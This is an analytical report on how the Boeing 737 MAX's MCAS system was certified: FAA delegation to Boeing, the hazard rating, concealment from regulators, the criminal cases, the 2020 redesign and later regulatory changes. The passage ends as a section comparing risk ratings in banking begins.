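It is less clear whether certifying the MAX as an entirely new airplane would have exposed the problem. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a wide range of experts, who consistently said that a new certification would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told a Senate committee that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect", partly because the chosen route severely limited the study of how pilots would interact with the airplane's systems. The engineer may be right about that study, but the FAA would still have had to decide which of many new features to examine itself, and it would have relied on Boeing's descriptions to decide.

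The FAA uses issue papers to raise and settle unusual or difficult certification questions. It had 88 for the MAX, including eight on avionics, four on flight controls and two on software, but none specifically on MCAS. JATR thought FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have required one, because MCAS moved the stabilizer to change how the control column felt, whereas pilots and other systems use the stabilizer for trim. The team also thought the paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. JATR made this judgement after two crashes, but the first version of MCAS already gave reason for an issue paper. No one singled out MCAS for extra study of how pilots would deal with it either, so no one designed tests for that purpose.

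### The two safety assessments

The FAA handed more of the work to Boeing as certification went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, the documents that set out how the manufacturer will show compliance for each part of the airplane. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. JATR did not study other manufacturers exhaustively, but observed that the FAA did not seem to delegate the acceptance of certification plans widely elsewhere.

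Two of these plans covered MCAS, one for the stabilizer and one for the autoflight system, whose computers ran the MCAS software. Each included a system safety assessment, and at first the FAA kept the authority to approve both.

Boeing proposed that the FAA delegate all the compliance findings in the stabilizer plan. In April 2015 the FAA agreed to delegate several items but retained the safety assessment. Boeing submitted a revised assessment in November 2016, about eight months after it had given MCAS more authority. In December the FAA accepted the assessment and added a note delegating its approval to Boeing's ODA unit.

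The FAA kept responsibility for approving the autoflight assessment until January 2017, when Boeing submitted another revision. The FAA rejected this revision because some of the information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated final approval to Boeing, to be given once the corrections were complete. The FAA certified the airplane on 8 March.

The FAA evidently recognised that the assessments were important, since it kept responsibility for them for most of the program. But it gave up that responsibility in the last few months, when the documents should have described the finished design. It knew that the autoflight assessment contained mistakes and left Boeing to decide when they were fixed.

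Keeping the assessments might not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's Boeing office reviewed its oversight of MCAS and prepared a draft report dated 8 February 2019. In it, the office found that an independent reviewer could not have evaluated Boeing's safety assessment as a standalone document, or understood from it everything MCAS did and how it was linked to other systems. JATR similarly concluded that the certification documents would not have shown FAA specialists where MCAS got its signals or how far it could move the stabilizer. A careful FAA engineer would have needed a reason to suspect that information was missing, and would then have had to ask for it.

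### Who knew about the redesign

Some people at the FAA knew that MCAS had become more powerful. Test pilots in its Seattle certification office took part in tests of the new version, but according to the House Committee, they did not tell other offices. The group that decided how much training pilots needed agreed to leave MCAS out of the crew manual without knowing about the redesign. That group learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash, as did the office that had delegated the MCAS certification work to Boeing. The FAA had no single authority overseeing the whole certification.

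AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) summarises the Inspector General's finding that Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the changes, including the large increase in how far MCAS could lower the nose. Boeing's lawyer replied to the House Committee that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines about MCAS by name and had described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing called MCAS new in some communications. But separate groups received the information in pieces, which JATR thought made it hard for any of them to recognise what MCAS could do.

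In February 2016, a month before the redesign, an authorized representative complained in an email that some Boeing groups gave the FAA a detailed plan for testing and certification while others gave none, and that there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting (or rejecting)". The Inspector General's second report, in 2021, blamed the FAA's own guidance and processes as well. Their limitations led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

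### Compliant and unsafe

The FAA never finalised its draft review of February 2019, which found no "noncompliances" despite the gaps in Boeing's information. The office that wrote it was judging its own oversight, which is a reason for caution. Its conclusion is still plausible, because the rules allowed a single sensor under a major rating.

The rating itself could also comply with the rules. Boeing's functional hazard assessment for the flight controls used four assumptions about pilots, which JATR describes as a way of complying with FAA regulations and guidance. One, taken from the FAA's flight-test guidance, was that a pilot who feels a heavy control force will immediately act to reduce it, for example by trimming. The crews in the two accidents did not react that way. But an FAA reviewer would have found it hard to object to an assumption the agency had published, and Boeing had little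 reason to test it on airline pilots.

JATR also criticised Boeing for demonstrating compliance one change and one regulation at a time. Some Boeing engineers it spoke to concentrated on meeting individual requirements without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them. The team's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote to the FAA that systems may interact in ways the rules do not cover, and that complying with every rule therefore "does not necessarily ensure safety".

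The MAX may not have fully complied, either. JATR members asked the FAA to re-examine the plane's compliance with three rules, on flight guidance systems, the flight manual and stall demonstrations. They also reported that the safety analyses and documents were so fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

The two parties in Congress drew different lessons from the finding that the FAA had followed its procedures. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, the committee's leading Republicans argue that the FAA followed the certification process of the time and relied on assumptions that it and Boeing must now re-evaluate. The same committee's Democratic staff say that two crashes of a compliant airplane prove the regulatory system is "fundamentally flawed". Both positions imply that an FAA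 official could have applied the process correctly and still approved the MCAS rating.

### Concerns that stayed inside Boeing

The authorized representatives were better placed than the FAA to notice the problem, since they worked alongside the designers and saw internal documents. Some asked about the single sensor in 2015 and about repeated activation in 2016, but their colleagues explained both concerns away, and the House Committee found that neither reached the FAA. Others knew about the test pilot's slow response in 2012 and did not tell the FAA either.

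Boeing's representatives had no specific duty to report such concerns. Their task was to determine whether a design met the requirements, and a concern about a design that did was not a finding of noncompliance. The low rating weakened this check too, because it left a representative who disliked the single sensor with no formal ground for rejecting it.

People also stayed silent about matters of fact, not only matters of judgement. In 2017 a representative did not tell the FAA that the cockpit alert that warns when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree was not working on most of the MAX fleet, although the certified design required the alert.

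Representatives who did want to object may also have feared the consequences. In an internal Boeing survey of November 2016, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. The House Committee says in one place that the 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure, but its fuller discussion of the survey says more cautiously that they "perceived potential" pressure. The survey does not show that anyone pressed a representative over MCAS, and employees with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

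Still, this was Boeing's own survey, done while the company was taking over the last of the certification work. The MAX's former program manager and chief project engineer told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue. The FAA later took the pressure more seriously. FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020) quotes the Inspector General's finding that concerns about pressure at several Boeing sites led to a formal FAA compliance action in November 2018.

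FAA employees reported pressure too. One compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service believed that external pressure, for example from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the FAA's wider safety organisation responded.

### The argument for delegation

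The FAA could not certify modern airliners without delegating much of the work, because its staff is limited and manufacturers' engineers know their own systems better than any outsider. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for the same reasons. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and from 2010 to 2018 US airlines had a single passenger fatality. So extensive delegation can coexist with very safe flying, though many other things contributed to that safety record, and many of the airplanes in service predated the FAA's current delegation program (ODA).

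JATR similarly concluded that the amount of delegation does not by itself make airplanes less safe, provided that the FAA stays sufficiently involved and supervises the work. It thought that on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The team therefore recommended that the FAA review whether its Boeing office had enough experienced engineers and whether representatives could speak freely to those engineers. It left open whether ODA is desirable in general.

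The unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors were more critical. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, they warned that the agency's plans would reduce its engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent and replace early review with later audits, which were unlikely to find unsafe features. They thought it contrary to human nature to assume that a company under financial pressure would always judge its own compliance correctly. The unions had jobs to protect, but the Inspector General had independently found in 2015 that the FAA's checks on companies with ODA status often uncovered paperwork errors rather than problems that could disable a critical system.

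However, more FAA involvement might not have corrected the rating. The FAA recognised the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787 as new and set nine special conditions for them in 2007. In January 2013, batteries on two of the airplanes overheated, producing fire and smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet. The NTSB later concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission in its review.

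The House Committee also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour, including over the protection of rudder cables on the MAX. A specialist who questioned the MCAS rating would have needed those managers' support as well as the right information.

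## Was the low rating an error or a choice?

Boeing had reasons to want a light review of MCAS, and congressional investigators found documents describing some of them. Most of those documents concern how new MCAS would seem and how much training pilots would need, not its hazard class. Novelty, training and hazard class each had different consequences for Boeing, so evidence that it wanted one rated low is only weak evidence about the others.

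| Label | Question it answers | What a higher label could have cost | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad would a malfunction be? | More analysis, stricter software development, perhaps a second sensor | Boeing's engineers, subject to rejection by the FAA |
| Novelty | How different is the function from what already flies? | Closer examination by FAA specialists, perhaps an issue paper | FAA specialists, relying on Boeing's description |
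| Training | How much must a 737 NG pilot learn to fly the MAX? | Simulator sessions for airlines, longer manuals | The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, relying on what Boeing told it |

The labels can differ for the same part. An airplane's elevator is neither new nor hard to explain to a pilot, but losing it could be catastrophic.

### The plan to call MCAS an addition

The evidence of motive is strongest on whether MCAS counted as a new function. On 21 May 2013, Boeing employees recorded a problem in the company's database for tracking compliance items. "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", they wrote, because it meant changing manuals and training. They recommended looking into dropping the name MCAS and covering the function as "revised speed trim". Speed trim, an existing 737 function, also moves the stabilizer without a pilot's command.

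The group settled on a milder version, which one employee summarised in an email on 7 June. They would keep using the name MCAS internally but describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. The plan was meant to avoid "greater certification and training impact", and the employees noted that it let them keep the name "while not driving additional work due to training impacts and maintenance manual expansions". The authorized representative who approved it was supposed to act for the FAA, but the only benefits on record are savings for Boeing and its customers.

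Boeing defended itself in a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It insisted that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name, and argued that the 2013 meeting had ended with a decision to keep the name. The group did reject the proposal to drop it, but Boeing left out the other half of the decision, about what to say externally. The committee's staff considered the intent of the plan "clear".

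Some facts count in Boeing's favour. No senior officials attended the meeting. The description was also technically correct, because MCAS is part of the speed trim system. And Boeing did call MCAS new in some of its communications, so its employees did not follow the plan consistently. But the description could still mislead. KNKT pointed out that MCAS moves the stabilizer faster than speed trim does, and that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might have mistaken it for speed trim. JATR thought Boeing should have presented the MAX's MCAS as new even compared with the tanker's version, because the two differed so much in function and design.

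### The training goal and its price

The FAA has five levels of training for pilots who switch between versions of an airplane. Level A can consist of reading a bulletin. Level B might be a computer course and a short test. At Level E, pilots train in a full flight simulator or the airplane itself. One of the main goals of the MAX program was to keep training for NG pilots at Level B or lower.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, connected that goal with MCAS before the naming meeting. On 4 May 2013 he sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues, one of which was to keep the training to 16 hours or less at Level B. He listed an autopilot change, needed because MCAS had been added, among the threats to this. He later told the House Committee that Level B was "a design objective" and that his job was to make sure the airplane met it, along with the legal requirements.

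Boeing also had money at stake. It had reportedly promised Southwest Airlines, the MAX's first customer in the United States, a discount of $1 million per airplane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training. Other airlines would have had to pay for simulator time and take pilots off their schedules, which would have made the MAX less attractive.

A low training level is an ordinary commercial goal. It can also help safety, because pilots who fly two versions of an airplane are less likely to confuse them if they behave alike. The goal became dangerous when it influenced what Boeing told pilots about a system that could move the stabilizer on its own.

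### Taking MCAS out of the manual

In July 2014, Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot who worked on manuals and training, and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation. Two of the slides explained that MCAS would move the stabilizer nose-down by itself at a high angle of attack, and that it operated outside normal flight. This supports Boeing's claim that it told customers about MCAS, but the information did not reach the pilots, and Boeing later removed it from the documents it gave to airlines.

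On the morning of 30 March 2016, Teal and the program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved the redesign that let MCAS work at low speed. At 11:16 the same day, Forkner, by then chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an official in the Aircraft Evaluation Group and asked to delete MCAS from the flight crew manual and the training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That was a fair description of the old version, and the official, who had not heard about the new one, agreed to the deletion.

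The committee could not establish that the timing was coordinated, although it looks that way. The committee found no evidence on whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote the email. Leverkuhn said he had been unaware of the request, and Teal answered four questions about it with "I don't recall". Both thought someone should have told Forkner about the redesign, but neither was certain anyone had. Boeing had wanted to limit changes to the manuals since 2013, so Forkner could have sent the same request without knowing about the redesign.

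Ignorance is a weaker explanation for what Forkner did later. In November 2016, he encountered MCAS at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, according to messages that became public in 2019. In January 2017, he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables listing the differences between the NG and the MAX.

Boeing's stated reason was that pilots did not need the information. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, told the committee in October 2019 that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the airplane and not to "educate them on the system details". The committee's staff replied that, according to the 2013 minutes, the reason was to avoid the cost of more certification and training.

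Muilenburg may have been sincere in giving this reason. Manuals leave out a lot, and Boeing expected pilots to treat a malfunction as a runaway stabilizer, whatever the cause. Boeing repeated the argument to the FAA on 30 January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash and less than six weeks before the second crash, writing that its rationale for the removal remained valid. By October, its chief engineer for commercial airplanes, John Hamilton, had conceded that pilots wanted more information and said Boeing would provide it.

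### Did anyone lower the hazard class on purpose?

The committee's chapter on MCAS contains nothing about severity comparable to the 2013 minutes, and no quote from anyone at Boeing asking for a lower hazard class to save time or money.

The closest evidence of a deliberate choice is a May 2014 email summarising a meeting about whether to warn the crew when MCAS stopped working. "With annunciation, failure is minor", the writer noted, and without it, "failure is major". Boeing had sketched a dedicated warning light in November 2012 but dropped it, later explaining that the existing light for speed trim failures served the purpose. The email shows that people on the program knew how a design decision would change the hazard class. But a warning light does make a failure less dangerous, so it is legitimate to give a system with a light a lower class. The email was also about MCAS failing to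 act when the pilots needed it, whereas in the accidents it acted when it should not have.

The case for a deliberate choice therefore rests on inference. Boeing's engineers knew that the class affected the design. In 2012, the engineer who wrote about the slow test pilot asked whether to call the condition hazardous "and have the MCAS system designed to meet this". In June 2016, when the engineers decided against a redesign, they described their one change to MCAS as a "small work statement". Boeing also rewarded people for keeping to the schedule. Teal received company shares after the first flight in January 2016, partly for that reason.

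Other evidence suggests an honest mistake. Employees trying to hide the slow pilot's result probably would not have copied it into six revisions of the coordination sheet, even if the sheet stayed inside Boeing. The naming plan came six months after the November 2012 debate over the hazard class, so it cannot explain that debate. Teal and Leverkuhn told the committee in 2020 that they had not known about the slow reaction. Teal also said that when he approved MCAS, he had not known that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. This testimony served both men's interests, but if it is true, the two managers most responsible for the schedule and the training goal did not choose the rating to protect either one.

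Commercial pressure may also have led to the low rating without anyone deciding to lower the hazard class. Boeing's engineers had a test result that supported a convenient rating and little reason to pay for another test that might contradict it, which would explain why Boeing did not test more pilots after the slow reaction. This explanation fits the evidence better than a deliberate plan, but it is hard to tell apart from ordinary oversight because both would have left the same documents.

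The committee's staff were also cautious, writing that whether Boeing's removal of MCAS from the manuals and its silence about the slow test were "intentionally deceptive, or represented unintentionally poor judgement, is difficult to know". This was about what Boeing told others, and the staff did not accuse anyone of choosing a false hazard class.

Whatever the engineers intended, decisions about training could make the rating wrong, even when made by people who had no part in setting it. The hazardous rating assumed trained pilots who knew about MCAS, but the training goal and the removal of MCAS from the manual left airline pilots without that knowledge.

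### What the criminal cases settled

On 7 January 2021 Boeing and the US Justice Department announced a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company keeps its promises. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) describes the charge as conspiracy to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group. Boeing agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' heirs and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total. Michigan Public's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes* (2021) reported that Boeing admitted misconduct but did not plead guilty.

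Boeing admitted that it concealed information about changes to MCAS from the evaluation group, according to a summary by the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021). This is the best evidence that people at Boeing deceived the regulator on purpose. But the group decided on pilot training and had no part in approving the hazard class, so the admission does not show that the class was false or that anyone lowered it deliberately.

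Prosecutors also charged Forkner, whose lawyers had already denied that he misled regulators, according to the Deccan Herald. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021 on the theory that he had deceived the evaluation group and so defrauded the airlines that bought the MAX. In March 2022 a federal jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him, which means that prosecutors did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that he committed fraud. The verdict is in tension with Boeing's admission, since Forkner was the one who had asked the group to remove MCAS from the manual. It does not establish that the group had accurate information, and the jury did not have to decide whether the malfunction deserved a higher rating.

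The victims' families then challenged the 2021 agreement because prosecutors had negotiated it without consulting them. Federal law gave them a right to be consulted only if Boeing's crime had directly harmed their relatives. Judge Reed O'Connor found that it had, and in October 2022 he ruled that the Justice Department had violated the families' rights. Their lawyer Paul Cassell, who is not a neutral source, explains the reasoning in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026): if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented the crashes. The court therefore traced the deaths to a lie that affected training and did not need to consider the hazard class. It also made this finding in a dispute over victims' rights, not in a trial of Boeing.

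In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel covering an unused door came off a MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had violated the agreement, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge. O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. The violation concerned Boeing's conduct after 2021, so it adds nothing to what is known about the rating.

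In May 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and agreed not to prosecute. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms as $444.5 million more for the victims' families, $455 million for Boeing's safety and compliance programs, and a $243.6 million fine. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026).

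O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He had earlier called Boeing's offence possibly the deadliest corporate crime in US history, but he held that he could not block a dismissal merely because he disagreed with it. A federal appeals court upheld his decision on 31 March 2026 and had refused to rehear the case by 26 May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore has no conviction over MCAS, and no criminal jury has weighed the evidence against the company.

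Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that in August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The award compensates the family for its loss but does not settle why Boeing's engineers rated MCAS as they did.

A lawsuit by subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian could produce more evidence about what Boeing's leaders knew. The subsidiaries claim that Boeing overstated the MAX's safety when it sold them the airplanes. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that in August 2026 the subsidiaries asked a judge to order a former Boeing executive to testify, arguing that he had unique insight into what top corporate leaders heard during the MAX's development.

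## What did aviation change, and is the route closed?

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS and removed the weaknesses that the two crashes exposed. Congress changed the certification law a month later, and the FAA rewrote its rule on system safety in 2024. These legal changes make it harder to hide a dangerous function from the FAA, but the manufacturer still proposes the hazard class, and some of the new protections depend on that class.

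### The redesigned MCAS

The FAA (2020) issued a directive making the changes compulsory from 20 November 2020, citing the risk that one falsely high sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. The new software deals with the false reading and the repeated trim separately.

The software now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off both MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight and lights a warning, according to the FAA's (2020) review summary. The sensors differed by far more than that on both accident flights, so the comparison would have stopped MCAS. When the readings roughly agree, the software limits the effect of a jittery sensor by using the middle value of the two current readings and the value it used last. For example, with readings of 4 and 7 degrees and a previous value of 5, it uses 5.

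MCAS can also act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the pilots' trim switches no longer reset it. The software compares the stabilizer's position with where it was when MCAS first acted, and disables MCAS before the difference becomes too large for the pilots to hold the airplane level with the control column alone. The FAA doesn't expect this limit to be needed, because the other changes should prevent repeated activation.

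If one sensor fails in a way the computers recognise as invalid, the airplane can still fly with MCAS reading only the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If it did happen, MCAS could move the stabilizer once, by at most 2.5 degrees.

With two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it disables MCAS. That is acceptable only if the airplane is safe without MCAS. European test flights showed that the MAX remains stable and can land safely without it, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

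A faulty sensor still causes problems elsewhere in the cockpit. EASA observed that both the 737 NG and the MAX rely heavily on the crew to manage the failure of a single sensor, because several independent computers use its readings. In simulator tests, EASA found that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do. The revised procedure allows them to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker.

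### A catastrophic rating that forced a redesign

The FAA had delegated most of the original MAX's certification plans to Boeing. For the redesign of MCAS, it delegated none of the compliance findings, and its own test pilots used an engineering simulator to determine the hazard classes of failures.

In one of those tests, FAA and Boeing staff simulated two hardware faults inside a flight control computer, which runs the MCAS software, and the faults drove the stabilizer nose-down. The FAA office that oversees Boeing found the result unacceptable. Boeing then reclassified the failures as catastrophic, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report by a panel of experts who took no part in the original certification.

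The FAA described the fault as "extremely remote", the rules' term for the hazardous limit, so the design might have passed if Boeing had kept a hazardous rating. But the rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, however rare the failure is, so Boeing had to add protection. Each of the airplane's two flight control computers now checks the other's trim commands and blocks them if the two disagree for a total of one second. Boeing's supplier also developed the new software to level A, a stricter level than before.

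The panel's work on the software also shows that a check can miss problems when it starts from the wrong requirements. In May 2019 its members examined the software documents. They had no criticism of how the supplier had developed the program and were confident that it met its requirements. But they had assumed that the requirements were complete, and a more detailed safety analysis later led Boeing to change them.

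The wider review also found a violation that had nothing to do with hazard classes. A 2007 rule requires certain wires to be far enough apart that a wiring failure cannot create a hazard, and the wires that control the MAX's stabilizer were too close together. The rule already applied to the MAX, but the original certification had missed the violation. Boeing rerouted the wires in 12 areas of the airplane.

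### Testing with airline pilots

Boeing's original tests had used its own test pilots and left out the alerts that accompany a false sensor reading. For the redesign, Boeing and the FAA also put four airline crews, each with a captain and a first officer, in an engineering simulator. They prepared seven failure scenarios and gave each crew at least four. In one, a sensor vane broke off just after takeoff. In another, a sensor was wrong by 40 degrees. No one told the crews what to do. European and Canadian specialists observed the tests.

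Eight pilots are too few to show how slowly the slowest one in a hundred would react. This limit matters less than it did in 2012 because the redesign was meant to make safety depend less on how fast pilots react. The FAA concluded that no failure of the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, now requires immediate action or exceptional skill from pilots.

The outside experts thought Boeing's estimate of how often crews would mishandle a trim problem might have seemed reasonable from watching simulator sessions, but looked "optimistic" after two crashes. Because they could not verify how airlines around the world train their pilots, they would not say what reactions a manufacturer could reasonably expect from pilots.

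The review also took too much work to be a model for ordinary certification. More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on it in 22 months. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 33 years of work for one person, or more than a full year's work for all 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office. Even so, the FAA relied mostly on Boeing's data. It did about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed the results of more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. When the next airplane has a new function, the FAA will again have to choose what to examine.

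### What the 2020 Act requires

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, limits how far that choice can depend on the manufacturer's description. Manufacturers seeking approval for a large airplane must give the FAA safety-critical information even if the FAA has delegated the related findings. They must also report any later discovery or design change that would materially alter what they submitted. A company that knowingly breaches these duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

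Some of the duties apply whatever the hazard class, while others depend on it.

| Duty under the Act | What triggers it | Could a low hazard class avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the FAA how a system works and how it can fail | The system operates a function needed to control the airplane, or changes its flight path, without a pilot's command | No |
| Disclose a handling problem | The airplane meets the handling rules only with the help of software | No |
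| Disclose a dangerous failure | The manufacturer expects a hazardous or catastrophic outcome | Yes |
| Let the FAA validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the safety assessment | Failure of the feature could be hazardous or catastrophic | Yes |

MCAS would have met the first two conditions, so Boeing would have had to describe it to the FAA even with a major rating. The duty to report changes would also have covered the March 2016 redesign. Of the changes in the law, these disclosure requirements bear most directly on how MCAS escaped attention, although a written disclosure helps only if someone at the FAA reads and understands it.

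The last duty in the table is weaker, because a manufacturer that rates a failure too low also avoids the check on the assumptions behind the rating. The duty might still have applied to MCAS, since Boeing had classed a malfunction in a wind-up turn as hazardous. The FAA would then have had to validate Boeing's assumptions about pilots before delegating the safety assessments in the last months of certification.

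Since January 2022, the Act has also required companies such as Boeing to get the FAA's approval for each new authorized representative, which restores part of the older system in which the FAA appointed representatives itself. The Act makes it unlawful for supervisors at a manufacturer of large airplanes to interfere with the representatives' work.

In February 2024, an expert panel that the Act created found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising the management of its representatives. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and through the ranking that decides whom the company lays off first. A representative who challenged a hazard class would have more legal protection than in 2016, but could still be penalised in these ways.

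### What the 2024 rule changed

The FAA's rule on system safety assessments, in force since 26 September 2024, wrote the major, hazardous and catastrophic classes into US law, along with the probability limits and the ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe. Boeing already had to meet nearly the same requirements in Europe, where EASA approved the original MAX. EASA later said that no one had adequately pointed out to it that MCAS was new or critical. So the new US wording would probably not have stopped MCAS, because a system rated major can still rely on a single sensor.

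The more substantial change concerns hidden failures, which no one notices when they occur. Suppose a backup is broken, unnoticed, on one airplane in ten, and the fault it guards against occurs once in 100 million flight hours. The average probability of both is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit for a catastrophe, yet a tenth of the fleet is one fault away from a crash. The FAA now requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures where that is practical, and otherwise to shorten the time they can go unnoticed. Where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the chance of the hidden failure may not exceed one in 1,000. The chance in the example is 100 times that limit.

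The original MCAS did not fail this way, because a false reading reached it directly and it had no backup that could have been broken. The redesigned MCAS depends on a comparison that could stop working unnoticed, so the rule is more relevant to designs like the new one.

Applicants still carry out the assessments, including the classification. The FAA did clarify some boundaries. In the circular that accompanies the rule, it now advises classifying any failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, unless more specific guidance applies. But during the public consultation, the FAA rejected a proposal from Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, to tie the classes more closely to what pilots have to do. Under the proposal, a condition would count as major if pilots had to compensate considerably to keep control, and as hazardous if they had to compensate intensely.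 The FAA answered that its definitions already covered the crew's workload and that a change would make them differ from Europe's.

The line between hazardous and catastrophic also remains partly a matter of judgement. A hazardous condition may kill a "small number" of people, and the FAA had proposed guidance defining that number as one. Boeing and other companies called the definition too restrictive, and the FAA withdrew it. Applicants have drawn the line differently depending on the size of the airplane and the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept that. There is a reasonable case for this, since no one can reliably predict whether a failure would kill one person or two. But it leaves discretion over whether to class a failure as catastrophic, which would rule out a single-sensor design.

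### Assumptions about how pilots react

The NTSB made seven recommendations in 2019. It asked for tests that include every alert. It also asked the FAA to work with industry and specialists in human behaviour on better methods of validating assumptions about pilots, and then to add those methods to its rules and guidance. The tests with airline crews did much of this for the MAX itself.

The 2024 rule did not do it for other airplanes. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, and they date from 1999, 2002 and 2014. In the 2014 recommendation, which followed the investigation of the 787's batteries, the NTSB asked for guidance and training so that FAA engineers would make sure manufacturers identified and justified every assumption in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA responded ten years later in the new circular.

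In the 2020 Act, Congress also told the FAA to require safety assessments based on "realistic pilot response times" when a manufacturer makes significant changes to an existing airplane. The 2024 rule sets no such times. Its section on warnings requires the airplane to give pilots the information they need to act in time, but does not cover how long a manufacturer may assume they will take to respond.

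### Delegation to Boeing and the later MAX versions

The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed the company's authorization for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some MAX and 787 airplanes, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Those certificates confirm that a finished airplane matches its approved design, so they don't affect how engineers rate the hazard of a new function.

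The Inspector General's recent criticism has also focused on production. In October 2024, after the door panel came off a MAX in flight, he reported that the FAA's oversight was not effective at finding and resolving problems in Boeing's production. Weak production oversight does not prove that design review is weak too, but the FAA has to staff both.

Congress waived one of its new standards for two later versions of the MAX, the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10. The 2020 Act barred the FAA from approving large airplanes after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system that helps pilots see which warning matters most, and the MAX did not have one. Just before the deadline, Congress exempted both versions on condition that Boeing add a better check on angle-of-attack data and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings, and later fit both features to the MAX airplanes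 already in service. EASA had agreed with Boeing on the angle-of-attack improvement before it let the MAX return. The exemption meant that Boeing did not have to design a new cockpit and airlines did not have to operate two kinds of MAX, but pilots of the new versions will not have the alerting system that Congress had required two years earlier.

Boeing also asked for an exemption for the MAX 7 that relied on pilots to prevent a known hazard. The heating that keeps ice off the engine inlets could overheat them if it ran for more than about five minutes in dry air, and parts could then break away. Boeing proposed that pilots switch the heating off in time until it had a permanent fix, as the FAA already required on the MAX airplanes in service. Unlike the danger from MCAS, this one was publicly known, and Boeing had to make its request in public. After a senator objected that pilots might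 forget, Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024 and said it would redesign the system before the MAX 7 entered service.

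## How common is down-classification where it has been measured?

Investigators studied the MCAS rating closely because two airplanes had crashed. Nobody does the same for airplanes that fly safely, so the case can't show how often engineers rate a hazard too low. Measuring that requires many ratings and an independent check on them, either what later happened or how someone else rated the same risk. Researchers have found both in banking, where regulators let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and use those estimates to set how much capital the banks must hold.

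### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

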